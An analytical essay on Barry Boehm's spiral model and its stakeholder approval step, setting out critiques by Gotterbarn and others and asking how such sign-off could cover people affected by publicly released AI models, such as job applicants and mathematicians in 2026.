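# Stakeholder approval in AI development: can Boehm's rule cover people who cannot sign off?

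## What did Boehm's approval step require?

The spiral model is a method of developing software in repeated cycles, in which a team uses the risks it finds in one cycle to decide what to do in the next. The American software engineer Barry Boehm developed it at TRW, a defence and aerospace contractor, first used it successfully there in 1981, and spent decades afterwards correcting misreadings of it. Each cycle ends with a review, which is the approval step. The parties whose needs the project must meet to succeed, whom Boehm called its success-critical stakeholders, look at the results and either commit to another cycle or refuse.

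For a library catalogue or a payroll system, those parties can usually all meet in one room. A publicly released AI model affects far too many people for that, including many who never use it. Whether Boehm's rule is any use to them depends on what it required, and the commonly repeated version is stricter than the one he wrote.

### The 1988 spiral

In Boehm's usage, a process model sets out what a team should do next and for how long. The standard model in the 1980s was the waterfall model, a fixed sequence from requirements through design and coding to testing, with a finished document closing each early stage. Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, objected that this led teams to write elaborate specifications of screens and decision aids that they barely understood, and then to build large quantities of unusable code from them.

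Boehm drew his alternative as a spiral, in which distance from the centre represents the money spent so far and the angle represents progress through the current cycle. In each cycle, the team writes down its objectives for the part of the product it is working on, the different ways of building it, and constraints such as cost and schedule. It then compares the options with the objectives, which usually reveals uncertainties. The team tries to resolve these, perhaps by building a prototype, running a simulation or sending users a questionnaire. The team then chooses its next piece of work according to the remaining risks. It builds a better prototype if the main risk is that users will hate the interface, or follows something close to the waterfall process if the main risk is that components will not fit together.

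The next step is a review involving "the primary people or organizations concerned with the product". It covers everything the team produced in the cycle, the plan for the next one and the resources that plan needs. Boehm wrote that its main aim is to ensure that all the concerned parties are mutually committed to the next phase. He set no minimum size for the review. It might be a single walk-through of the design for one programmer's component, but for a major set of requirements it would bring together the organisations that develop, buy, use and maintain the system.

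Boehm's worked example, a set of software tools that TRW built for its own programmers, illustrates what "commitment" involved. The first cycle occupied five part-time people for two or three months, and at the end TRW committed only to funding the next phase. At the end of the second cycle, TRW committed an upcoming 100-person project to using the tools and formed a representative steering group so that the tools would not fit that one project too closely. In the third, staff from the 100-person project helped define the requirements and redirected them in several significant ways.

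Boehm reported that every project that used the full system of tools raised its productivity by at least 50 percent. But fewer projects at TRW, his own company, adopted it than he had expected, because it ran on Unix and many teams whose products ran on other systems turned it down. He had listed this risk but underestimated it.

### The six invariants

The diagram spread further than the explanation. At a workshop in February 2000, Boehm (2000), in *Spiral Development*, complained that people had taken the spiral for a string of small waterfalls, or believed that a project must visit every element of the picture in order and could never go back on a decision. He redefined the model as a "risk-driven process model generator", meaning a procedure for choosing a process to suit the project's risks. He then listed six properties that every genuine spiral process has. He called them invariants,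 and used each to rule out one or more "hazardous spiral look-alikes":

1. The team works out the operating concept, requirements, plans, design and key code together, instead of finishing one before starting the next.
2. Each cycle covers the critical stakeholders' objectives and constraints, the alternatives, the risks, a stakeholder review and a commitment to proceed.
3. Risk decides how much effort each activity gets.
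4. Risk decides how much detail each document or product gets.
5. Stakeholders make their larger commitments at three fixed milestones.
6. The team attends to the whole system over its whole life, and not only to writing the first version of the software.

The second and fifth contain the approval step, but the first is also relevant. In the early 1980s, TRW and a government customer relied largely on surveys of user needs when they wrote into a contract that a system for more than a thousand users must respond in under a second. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the software architects found that only a custom design could meet the target, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The two sides then built a prototype, which showed that four seconds would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A design with that response time cost $30 million. The users had asked for the wrong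 number because they had nothing to try. Even when the right people approve a requirement early, their approval can be a poor guide to what they will accept.

### Invariant 2 and its paraphrase

Under invariant 2, each cycle starts with what the critical stakeholders want and what limits they set. The team develops and evaluates alternatives for both the product and the way of building it, then identifies the risks of each alternative and tries to resolve them. Boehm left the technique and the amount of effort open, but said a team should weigh the danger of learning too little against the waste of gathering information that hardly matters. The stakeholders then review the results and commit to proceed "based on satisfaction of their critical objectives and constraints". Boehm warned that a project that skips any of these steps may commit too early to something that key stakeholders cannot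 accept or that carries too much risk.

A common paraphrase of the last two steps requires approval from all success-critical stakeholders and their commitment to the next cycle. This is much stronger than the original steps in two ways.

Invariant 2 does not require each party to approve separately. Boehm wrote in the same report that all success-critical stakeholders "must participate concurrently", but that requirement applies to reviewing risks and choosing a process at the start of a cycle. In 1988 he had named the mutual commitment of all concerned parties as the review's major objective, which makes it a goal.

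The paraphrase also differs from Boehm's wording in its use of "approval". People can withhold approval for any reason, whereas Boehm's test asks whether the work satisfies a party's critical objectives and constraints. A user organisation that finds the screens ugly but workable could therefore veto the project under the paraphrase, but would have no ground for stopping it under Boehm's test. This difference may never matter with four parties, but it would be decisive with four million, because the chance of unanimous approval shrinks with every person added. It also matters for people who cannot attend, because an outsider can investigate whether a design meets someone's critical conditions, but only that person can approve it.

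Commitment requires more of a stakeholder than approval does, because a party that only approves promises nothing. TRW's managers backed their approval with money and a 100-person project.

### Theory W

Boehm wanted this commitment for practical reasons. Boehm and Ross (1989), in *Theory-W software project management principles and examples*, argued that a software project manager will fully succeed if, and only if, the manager makes winners of everyone else involved, meaning the manager's superiors and subordinates and the software's customers, users and maintainers. They saw the manager mainly as a negotiator who looks for conflicts in which one party would gain at another's expense and tries to find arrangements that suit both.

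The claim later shifted from the manager to the system. Boehm, Lane, Koolmanojwong and colleagues (2014), in *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model*, put it as a theorem, on which a system succeeds if all its success-critical stakeholders come out as winners and fails if any of them does not. They gave four steps for making winners of them:

1. Identify all of the success-critical stakeholders.
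2. Understand how each of them wants to win.
3. Have them negotiate among themselves a set of plans, for the product and for the process, under which all of them win.
4. Control progress towards that result, and adapt it as things change.

A *win condition* is what a stakeholder must get from the system to count the outcome as a success. In a 1990s version of the spiral, Boehm moved the first three steps to the front of every cycle, so the diagram now showed where the objectives came from. When two win conditions conflict, the parties record an issue, propose options for resolving it, and try to reach an agreement.

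Half of the theorem is nearly true by definition. If the success-critical stakeholders are the people whose needs a project must meet to succeed, then a project that fails them has failed, and no project data could disprove that. The other half, that satisfying them is enough, is a substantive claim, and whether it is true depends on who counts as success-critical.

In Theory W, a stakeholder's refusal matters because it predicts trouble that the stakeholder can cause by not paying for the system, not using it or not maintaining it. The theory gives nobody a right to be asked. A manager who overrides a success-critical stakeholder has misjudged the project's prospects, since in Boehm's view, when one side wins and another loses, everybody generally ends up losing.

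### The three anchor points

The original spiral model lacked fixed milestones at which the parties could check progress and commit themselves. In the mid-1990s Boehm added three, which he called anchor points and compared to stages of family life.

| Milestone | What stakeholders commit to support | Main condition | Boehm's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Cycle Objectives | Designing the system's architecture | At least one design makes business sense | Getting engaged |
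| Life Cycle Architecture | The system's full life cycle | One detailed design, with every major risk removed or under a management plan | Getting married |
| Initial Operational Capability | Operating the system | Software, sites, users, operators and maintainers are ready | Having a first child |

At the first two milestones, the key stakeholders review six things: the operating concept, the results of prototyping, the requirements, the architecture, the plan for the system's life, and a "feasibility rationale". The rationale argues that a system built to the architecture would do what the other five items describe, within the budget and schedule. If the argument fails, the package goes back for rework.

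Boehm set a stricter rule for these two milestones: "Stakeholder concurrence on the milestone elements is essential." Concurrence means agreement, so this sentence is closer to the common paraphrase than anything in invariant 2. For the requirements, however, the first milestone calls for concurrence only on "essentials", and the second only on the stakeholders' "priority concerns". The parties that Boehm wanted the first milestone's plan to identify include the general public. Any number of cycles may pass between the two milestones, and the end of an ordinary cycle falls under the looser wording of invariant 2.

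Boehm favored the strong rule because he thought parties who have agreed to the plans tend to treat an unexpected setback as a shared problem, while parties bound only by a contract become adversaries. He also gave stakeholders a veto on a stated ground. The conditions of the second milestone let them hold up a project that tries to proceed without a settled architecture.

Stakeholders were supposed to be able to refuse without losing much, at least early on. Boehm compared funding a spiral project to stud poker, in which a player puts in a couple of chips, sees two cards, and can fold without great loss. Boehm, Lane and colleagues turned this into explicit choices at each review. If the risk is too high and nobody can address it, the stakeholders adjust the scope or priorities, or discontinue the project. The same group also tightened the basis for approval. The developer must supply evidence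 of feasibility, independent experts must validate it, and any gap in the evidence counts as a risk.

They illustrated the need for this with an imagined government programme to let one operator fly four remotely piloted aircraft. At the design review, the contractor cannot show how the system would cope with network outages or missing aircraft. The customers pass the design anyway, because the only alternative is to declare the review a failure. The programme ends at $3 billion and 80 months, with one operator per aircraft. In a second version, the customers release money in four steps, from $25 million up to $675 million, reviewing the evidence before each one. They learn early that four aircraft per operator is unrealistic, and get the same one-to-one system for $1 billion in 42 months. Both versions were constructed from representative projects elsewhere, so the figures are illustrations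 and not data. But the first review is plausible. The right people attended and gave their approval, which was no evidence that the design would work.

### Who may speak for a stakeholder

A user community or a maintenance department cannot attend a meeting, so it sends someone. Boehm warned project groups against "having the appearance but not the reality of stakeholder participation", which is what they get when they accept an unqualified member onto the team. He set five criteria. The member should be:

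- representative, in the sense of putting forward the organisation's position and not a personal one;
- empowered to make commitments that the organisation will honour;
- knowledgeable about what the organisation most needs in order to succeed;
- collaborative;
- committed.

In *Balancing Agility and Architecture*, Boehm (2009) kept the list but replaced "empowered" with "authorized", which gives the acronym CRACK. He also asked stakeholders to supply alternates.

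Three of the five criteria presuppose an organisation that can hold a position for the member to represent and honour the commitments the member makes. A maintenance department can do this, but people who have nothing in common except that a system affects them cannot, however well their supposed representative understands them. Boehm did not discuss that case here, and he hardly needed to for the projects he had in mind.

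Boehm also worried about too much participation, even by the people whose agreement he called essential. He required all success-critical stakeholders to take part in reviewing risks, then immediately added in a parenthesis that risk considerations should also keep their "overparticipation" from impeding progress. He gave no threshold, but Invariant 3 suggests how he would have set one. Under it, a team should stop any activity, such as testing, at the point where more of it would raise the total risk, which he measured as the probability of a loss times its size. This presumably applies to consultation too.

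Boehm's example for invariant 2 is about too little participation. A project at the University of Southern California (USC) was developing a web-based viewer for oversized library items such as newspapers and large images. The first prototype used a commercial product called ER Mapper, which was fast and powerful but ran well only on Windows. Many of the library's users had Macintosh or Unix systems. The initial review still approved ER Mapper because of early indications that versions for those systems would be available soon, but further investigation showed that they were a long way off. A later review replaced ER Mapper with Mr. SID, a less powerful product that ran on all three systems, and the team lost a good deal of work.

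The review took place as it should have, but it approved the wrong product. Boehm thought that a representative of the Mac or Unix users would have made the team do the necessary research earlier. That is plausible, though it is a judgement about what would have happened. The reviewers seem to have known about the other users, since they had looked into when the missing versions would arrive, but they lacked somebody with a strong reason to doubt the answer. On this reading, a stakeholder's presence matters more for the suspicion it brings than for the information.

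### The evidence from the USC library projects

The best-documented trial of these ideas took place in the same library. *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (Boehm, 2000) is a report to the US defence agencies that funded the research. It covers several years of student projects and reprints a case study of the first two years, which Boehm and colleagues had published in 1998.

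In a master's course that Boehm taught, teams of about six students built multimedia archives for USC librarians. In the first year, 15 teams worked on 12 applications, including ones for medieval manuscripts, student films and corporate filings. A librarian supplied a problem statement of a few sentences. The team then had 11 weeks to pass the first two anchor points and turn the statement into prototypes, plans and specifications that typically ran to 200 pages. The parties negotiated through a program called WinWin, in which they entered win conditions, issues, options and agreements.

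The librarians did not enter their own positions. To save them time, the organisers had two students on each team enter the users' side of the negotiation after working with a representative of the user community. Two more students represented the customer's concerns and two the developer's, so much of the bargaining between stakeholders took place among classmates.

Negotiation took longer than planned, and the organisers moved the first deadline back a week, after which all 15 teams delivered. The librarians changed their minds about some agreements when they saw the prototypes, so the next year's teams negotiated and built prototypes at the same time. At times librarians could not give input on critical decisions, and the teams had to redo work. Six projects continued into the second semester, and all delivered on time. The clients of five were delighted and wanted to adopt or extend what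 they had received.

The library put one of the five applications into use. It belonged to the student film archive, the only client with the budget, staff and facilities to keep its application running. The other four clients were knowledgeable, collaborative and by all accounts committed, but they lacked the authority to make the library pay for anything, which is what "empowered" refers to in the five criteria. For the second year, the organisers chose applications mainly by whether the client could sustain the product. Of that year's 16 projects, five went forward to full development, and four of those were moving into library operations when the case study appeared.

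In the case study, clients' average satisfaction on a scale of one to five rose from 4.3 in the first year to 4.7 in the second. The final report's table shows a smaller gain over the same two years, from 4.46 to 4.67. The table covers 105 teams at USC and Columbia University between 1996 and 2000. At USC, the number of teams failing the first anchor point review dropped from 4 of 15 to none of 21. At Columbia, 10 of 20 undergraduate teams and 6 of 13 graduate teams failed it. Only one team across both universities failed the second review.

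These numbers suggest that small teams can use the method and that their clients like the results. They do not show that stakeholder commitment caused the success. Boehm had no comparison group of teams using another method. Between the first and second years, the organisers also improved the training, introduced new design tools, cut the paperwork by about a third and chose the projects differently, and any of these changes could have raised the ratings. The people running the trial had also invented the method. The negotiation program did not catch on outside the classroom in that form, partly because strict rules, such as locking any item under a vote, made it too awkward for negotiations that needed flexibility.

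By 2014, Boehm, Lane and colleagues had counted more than 200 projects with real clients and 2,000 students in the course. The most important limit here is the small scale of each project, which adding more projects of the same kind does not change. Each had a handful of developers and a client they could visit. For the first year's work, Boehm and his colleagues named only three primary stakeholders: the library's information technology staff, its operations staff and their own research centre. They counted the library's users under operations.

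## Who counts as success-critical, and did Boehm leave outsiders out?

Boehm's theorem requires a project to make winners of its success-critical stakeholders, but not of anyone else. In his writings on the milestones, this group includes people outside the project, beyond those who pay for the system, build it, use it or maintain it. The library projects do fit the common claim that he drew the group only from within the project.

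### Boehm on the general public

In *Anchoring the Software Process*, a 1996 article on the three milestones, Boehm wrote that a representative of the general public should be a stakeholder where safety, privacy or similar public issues matter. His 2000 report also included the general public among the parties to identify at the first milestone.

Boehm's rule allows for outsiders, so the claim that he left them out is wrong, though it is fairly accurate about whom he had in mind. When he warned against excluding key stakeholders, his three examples were excluding developers from defining the system, users from building it, and maintainers from either. None of the worked examples in the 2000 report includes a member of the public.

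He also left open who would appoint the public's representative. Suppose a hospital commissions a system for patient records, which raises a privacy issue. The hospital could invite a privacy charity, the city council could nominate somebody, or the patients could hold a vote. Each method would probably produce a different person with different ideas of what is essential, and a hospital that makes the choice itself can pick someone likely to agree with it. Boehm's five criteria for representatives give little help because they presuppose an organisation, which the general public is not.

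Boehm also did not say what happens if the public's representative refuses to concur. Read literally, his rule of concurrence at the first two milestones would give the representative a veto. *High Maturity Is Not A Procrustean Bed* (Boehm, Turner and colleagues, 2014), published much later, comes closest to a worked example. It describes a project in which the stakeholders responsible for safety find at a review that the developers have brought too little evidence. The project goes back a phase so that the developers can produce more, for instance with a fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident.

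Developers can resolve that refusal by supplying the evidence the objectors want. A representative who thinks the system should not exist at all is a harder case. In another of the article's examples, a competitor reaches the market first and the project stops making business sense, but ending it still requires the stakeholders' concurrence. If continuing and stopping both require agreement, a single refusal produces a deadlock, and presumably whoever controls the money then decides.

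### Power over the project and exposure to it

Somebody can count as a stakeholder because they can make the project fail or because the project affects them. The public representative of 1996 seems to be included for the second reason, since a leak of medical records harms patients whether or not they can do anything to the hospital. The term "success-critical" reflects the first reason, which Boehm's group also later gave for paying attention to stakeholders.

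Boehm and colleagues warned that success-critical stakeholders whose interests a project neglects "may underperform, decline to use, or block the use of the results". Each of these takes a particular kind of power. Only people who work on a project can underperform on it. Declining to use a system hurts the project only if it needs those users and they have an alternative, and blocking a system takes legal or political power. A project could therefore ruin the life of someone who has none of these powers without facing any of the three consequences.

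According to the same article's accountability principle, stakeholders who are not held accountable for their commitments may not make decisions in time, or may turn to other work when the project needs them. This principle also assumes that stakeholders have something to commit.

There is little evidence for even this power-based argument. The article cites 20 award-winning software projects from 2002 to 2005 as role models and counts how many explicitly followed the group's other principles. Sixteen developed different parts of the system concurrently, 15 committed to it in increments and 14 let risk drive the work. The article has no figure for stakeholder involvement because the project summaries did not discuss it.

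Crossing the two reasons gives four combinations:

| Can the party make the project fail? | Does the project affect the party? | AI example | Position under Boehm's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A company that has built its main product on the model and could switch to a rival's | The project must make it a winner |
| Yes | Hardly | A planning officer who can refuse permission for the data centre that would run the model | The project must satisfy the officer |
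| No | Yes | A job applicant whom an employer rejects on the model's advice | No claim |
| No | No | A violin maker, if the model only reads chest X-rays | No claim |

The applicant's position is troubling because she may never learn that the employer used a model, and the developer loses nothing when she fails to get the job. Boehm's remark about public issues might justify including somebody to speak for her, but the theorem gives no reason to. The theorem can also include people it shouldn't. If the only test is the power to cause failure, anyone with that power counts, even a planning officer who is holding out for a favour.

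Powerful stakeholders are also much easier to find than affected ones. A company that can take its business elsewhere will say so. To find the applicant, the developer has to investigate what its customers do with the model and how that affects people. For a general-purpose model, this investigation has no obvious end. Almost nobody belongs in the violin maker's row, because almost everybody deals with some organisation that could use such a model.

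A person's place in the table can also change. Rejected applicants might find a lawyer, or a legislature might give them a right of appeal, and they would then have some power over the project. The best defence of Boehm is based on this possibility.

### Gotterbarn's objection

Don Gotterbarn, of the Software Engineering Ethics Research Institute at East Tennessee State University, thought the whole field defined failure too narrowly. In *Reducing Software Failures*, he argued that a system can be delivered on time, within budget and exactly as specified, and still fail because of how it affects people.

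Gotterbarn's main example was Aegis, the radar and weapons system on the cruiser USS *Vincennes*. On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, over the Persian Gulf. Gotterbarn wrote that Aegis met every requirement its developer and customer had set, but that its designers had not considered the sailors who would use it or the conditions they would work in. He called the user interface "a primary factor" in the shooting, which he said killed 263 people.

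This death toll is wrong. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reported that some 290 people from six nations were on board, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, which covered the release of the findings, reported 290 deaths.

His account of the cause is partly right. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. The crew made the mistakes while fighting a group of small boats, and they had only about seven minutes between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. One operator identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter from a momentary signal, which may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Another kept reporting that it was descending towards the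 ship, when his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts attributed his error to stress and to people's tendency to reject data that do not fit their expectations.

But a better design would have made some of these errors harder to make. The equipment that read the identification signals did not automatically follow the aircraft the operator had selected, so he had to keep adjusting its range by hand. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended more "human engineering" of the displays, so that the captain and his main assistants would not have to look back and forth between them for vital information. Poor display design contributed to the disaster, but calling it "a primary factor" goes further than the findings did. Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran, although the American military was investigating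 itself and had reasons to prefer other explanations.

Gotterbarn used the case to criticise Boehm's WinWin version of the spiral, in which the parties negotiate their win conditions in every cycle. He thought it came closer than any other method to covering the right people, because the team has to identify the stakeholders again each time. But he objected that it had no method for finding the "ethically relevant" stakeholders and no ethical basis for the negotiation.

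With Aegis, the team would begin with the navy's win conditions. In a later cycle it would identify the sailors, who want to be able to tell whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and would add that to the plan. Nothing in the procedure would then lead the team to the passengers. Gotterbarn made the same complaint about methods that explicitly allow for "indirect" stakeholders. He wrote that in practice these methods identify only people who have a business relation to the customer, and would have missed those killed by falling debris from a Patriot missile.

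Clearer displays for the sailors would probably have helped the passengers too, but the two groups' interests conflict when the crew is unsure whether an aircraft is hostile. The *Vincennes* had classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe wrote that a captain cannot resolve every ambiguity before he acts to protect his ship. Someone has to decide how unsure a crew can be and still fire. If the navy and its crews negotiate this between themselves, neither has much reason to argue for the people on the aircraft.

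Gotterbarn also objected that the method assumes all stakeholders are equally aware of their own win conditions and equally good at describing them. Because they are not, he expected the negotiation to be unjust and the system to fail. His other objection was that the method gives all requirements the same status. As he read it, everything is open to negotiation, and the parties never reject a requirement because it is morally impermissible or insist on one because it is morally required.

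### What Boehm could say in reply

Boehm did not rely on people to describe what they want. In the 2000 report, he wrote that users who have to specify the screens of a new system will generally say "I'll know it when I see it", and this was one of his reasons for building prototypes before fixing the requirements. A user who struggles to explain what they want can still object to a bad prototype. Confident speakers will still do better in any meeting, but using prototypes removes much of the objection about skill.

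The objection about negotiability is also overstated. Under Theory W, no success-critical stakeholder has to give up a condition they consider essential. Laws and safety standards can enter each cycle as constraints. If a representative of the public finds a certain risk of death unacceptable, a plan that carries that risk is not win-win, and the parties have to look for another.

Boehm could defend his approach to finding stakeholders by pointing to his 1996 remark and to a step in the WinWin spiral that Gotterbarn did not discuss. Early in each cycle, the team has to determine the conditions under which the system "would produce win-lose or lose-lose outcomes for some stakeholders". A team that took this step seriously for a ship's missile system would soon think of civilian aircraft.

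Boehm could add that people without power today may have some later. Those whom a system harms can sue, protest or vote, and a manager who plans for the system's whole life, as the sixth invariant requires, should anticipate this. On this view, the success-critical group will eventually include most of the people a system seriously harms. The belief that win-lose situations turn into lose-lose ones would then lead managers to protect these people, as an ethical principle would.

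That is a prediction, and Gotterbarn's own example counts against it. About 290 people died. Crowe asked for better displays, but in the same memorandum he strongly endorsed deploying an Aegis cruiser to the region. The navy planned to modify the displays and disciplined nobody. The passengers and their families lost, but Aegis was still a success by the measures of its customer, the navy.

The defence of negotiation has a similar gap, because it covers only people who take part or have someone to speak for them. A prohibition on killing bystanders should hold even if nobody invites a bystander to negotiate. Gotterbarn was therefore right about the two points he put first, the missing search method and ethical basis. Boehm himself discussed the ethics of his method in a 2006 chapter, and Collins and colleagues had already applied the philosopher John Rawls's ideas about justice to software.

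### Gotterbarn's search method

Gotterbarn modelled his own remedy, the Software Development Impact Statement, on the environmental impact statement. In the 2002 version of *Reducing Software Failures*, published in the Australasian Journal of Information Systems, he told the analyst to ask whose behaviour, daily routine, work, job, livelihood, community or experiences the project will affect. Everyone identified this way is a stakeholder, whether or not they have money or influence.

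The analyst then takes moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "don't kill", "don't deceive" and "don't deprive of freedom", and draws up a grid for each. The rows are the system's requirements and the columns are the stakeholders. In each cell, the analyst records whether meeting that requirement might break the rule for that group. If it might, the team changes the requirement or adds a task to address the problem.

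With Aegis, a column for nearby civilian aircraft would have been hard to leave blank. The method is also compatible with Boehm's, and *Enhancing Risk Analysis Using Software Development Impact Statements* (Gotterbarn, 2001) builds it into a version of the spiral model. *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development* (Gotterbarn and Rogerson, 2005) reports its use on projects on several continents and treats its successes as strong evidence that narrow objectives are a root cause of failed projects. This overstates the evidence, because the method's success on some projects doesn't show why others failed.

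The method has two limits as a supplement to the approval step. First, Gotterbarn wanted to leave people who are "ethically remote" from the project off the list of stakeholders, but the method does not say where remoteness begins, and for a general-purpose AI model the analyst's three questions cover most of the population. Second, the analyst who fills in the cells works for the developer, so the passengers get a column in the grid but are protected only by that analyst's judgement.

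### Which outsiders get attention

Management theorists had meanwhile tried to explain why managers listen to some stakeholders and ignore others. In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that a stakeholder's salience, meaning the priority that managers give to its claims, depends on three attributes. *Power* is the ability to get the firm to do what it otherwise would not. *Legitimacy* means that others regard the claim as proper. *Urgency* means that the claim matters a great deal to the stakeholder and cannot wait. The more of these attributes a manager perceives, the more attention the stakeholder gets. Gotterbarn drew on this theory for his method. In *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (2018), Wood, Mitchell and colleagues mapped the large body of research that followed the theory.

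The theory usefully splits the third row of the table. A rejected applicant who needs work this month has a legitimate and urgent claim but no power, which makes her what Mitchell, Agle and Wood called a dependent stakeholder. Their example was the local residents affected by the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, who could not force the company to do anything and relied on the state government and the courts to act for them. A user who is mildly irritated by a chatbot's tone has neither power nor an urgent claim, so a developer could reasonably deal with the applicant first.

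But this theory mainly describes what managers do. Its prediction that a dependent stakeholder will get less attention than one who also has power is not a judgment that this is right. Salience also depends on the manager's perceptions, so someone the developer has never heard of has none.

### Alexander's onion and its surrogates

The British requirements engineer Ian Alexander thought that projects kept failing because they overlooked whole groups of people. In *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders* (2005), he drew a project as an onion with the product at its centre. The next ring holds the people who operate and maintain the product. Around them are those who benefit from its output, along with its purchaser and champion. The outermost ring is the wider environment, which includes regulators, developers, investors, and what Alexander called negative stakeholders.

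A negative stakeholder is a role that the product could harm, or that could try to harm the product. The category includes both householders near a planned railway and hackers. One of Alexander's examples, written long before chatbots, is employees who find that "intelligent" software has reduced their power to make decisions. Grouping victims with attackers is useful to engineers because either may matter to the design, but it is odd, and Alexander suggested that hostile parties might deserve a category of their own.

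Alexander insisted that distance from the centre is no guide to importance. English Heritage, a body that protects historic buildings, stopped a railway resignalling project the day before launch because the work would have demolished a Victorian viaduct. It did not need to know or care about signalling. The case fits the planning officer's row of the table and slightly supports Boehm's prediction that neglected outsiders come back. However, most affected people do not have a powerful body to defend them, as the viaduct did.

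He also checked his onion against Volere, an existing template that lists 37 stakeholder roles for projects to consider. By his classification, 25 of these are developers or consultants, so a team could cover most of the list while consulting few people outside the project. Only two, the project's opponents and public opinion, are negative stakeholders.

Alexander's most useful contribution here is his account of surrogates, who act for people who cannot speak for themselves. A surrogate who did this in the approval step would be a proxy. He distinguished four kinds:

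- A *typical consumer*, such as a driver whom a car company pays for an opinion of a new model, is a real user but may not be typical.
- An *operator of the current product*, such as a soldier who helps to specify equipment for 25 years ahead, knows the work as it is now, which may be a poor guide to what it will become.
- A *project intermediary*, such as an engineer who writes down other people's requirements, understands development but may misinterpret those people, or invent requirements for them.
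- A *salaried authority*, such as an aviation regulator, has the law behind it but may be remote from both the public and the product.

All four can offer only a belief about what somebody else wants, which Alexander compared to hearsay in court. Sometimes the evidence is even weaker. Alexander reports that the requirements consultant Suzanne Robertson and her colleagues invented a Scandinavian systems analyst called Erik, pinned a photograph from an airline magazine to their noticeboard, and consulted him whenever they were stuck. Erik apparently helped them finish the job, but an invented person could not have stopped it.

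Of the four, only the salaried authority settles both questions that Boehm left open about the public's representative. The government appoints the regulator, and the law determines what happens when the regulator refuses. An aviation authority certifies a component only after it receives a satisfactory safety case, so it can block certification by refusing, which Erik could not do. This works only where the law gives a regulator that power, and only for the harms the law covers.

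### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians are a good test case because AI affects them strongly and they are unusually able to explain how. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies' drive to solve famous ones as a benchmark was harming mathematics, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

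Younger mathematicians have a more immediate worry about their careers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. People anxious about their careers may have been more likely to answer. But almost all the respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the proportion could well be higher now.

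Mathematicians are, by any ordinary standard, affected parties with legitimate and urgent claims. Whether they are success-critical depends on whether they can do the three things that Boehm's group thought neglected stakeholders might do, and they can do little of any of them. Those who work for AI companies could underperform or resign, but the companies can recruit from a generation that doubts it has a future at universities. Quanta Magazine (2026), in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November, so a student who declined to use the models would be at a disadvantage against colleagues who used them.

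They cannot block the work either. On 26 October, about six weeks after the declaration, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, objected that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. Their objection came after the result was finished, and because a computer had already checked the proof, a refusal to examine it would probably have lost OpenAI some prestige and little else.

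Boehm's remark about the general public may not help mathematicians, because the decline of a profession is not obviously a public issue in the way that safety or privacy is. If a developer wanted a mathematician at its release review, where it decides whether to deploy a model, it would still have to choose one. The medallists are the obvious candidates because they are famous, articulate and already organised. They would speak with authority about the loss of understanding, but their own jobs are probably safe.

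## What does a sign-off do, and can anything replace it?

Suppose a developer did invite one of the medallists to its release review and asked her to sign the decision. Her signature would do several jobs at once, and for some of them it hardly matters that she is not the graduate student who may lose a career. Boehm had little need to separate these jobs, because they come together when a handful of parties meet in one room. There are five:

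1. *Information.* The review brings out the signer's win conditions and whether the work meets them.
2. *Commitment.* The signer promises to support the next cycle with money, staff or use.
3. *Veto.* The signer can stop the work by refusing.
4. *Answerability.* The decision has a name on it, so people know whom to blame if it turns out badly.
5. *Legitimacy.* The signer's agreement makes it acceptable to do something to them that would otherwise wrong them.

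### What is left when the signer is absent

Of the things a sign-off provides, information is the easiest to preserve when someone cannot sign. In *Value Based Software Engineering*, Boehm, Port and Sullivan reviewed a 1995 survey of several hundred software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm. Only 16 percent of the projects had finished within their planned budget and schedule. Incomplete requirements accounted for 13.1 percent of the failures and lack of user involvement for 12.4 percent. Boehm and his co-authors widened the second category to "lack of critical-stakeholder involvement", since projects also fail when managers, customers or maintainers are not involved. These percentages reflect what IT managers told Standish, and managers may well prefer to blame absent users.

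Much of the trouble with incomplete requirements came from neglected "off-nominal" requirements, which specify what the system must do in unusual conditions. They recommended that teams rank such situations by risk, rather than rely on a signature. A team can do this on behalf of a job applicant it will never meet. It can interview people whom employers have rejected on a model's advice and measure how often the advice was wrong. But it would still lack the suspicion that the applicant would bring to the meeting. The USC library project lacked that kind of suspicion when it chose the wrong viewer.

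No replacement for a sign-off can commit someone who has not signed, because nobody can pledge another person's money or patience without their authority. With third parties this often matters little to the project, since the applicant, for example, had nothing to pledge. But Boehm expected that parties who had agreed to a plan would treat a setback as a shared problem, and a developer cannot expect that of someone who never agreed. The developer can still bind itself to compensate people who have signed nothing.

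A veto can pass to somebody else, as when an aviation regulator refuses a certificate. People who hold a veto over their own affairs can trade it, for instance by accepting a neighbour's building work in return for a new fence. But a proxy has to guess what the person would accept, and a cautious proxy may turn down a deal the person would have welcomed.

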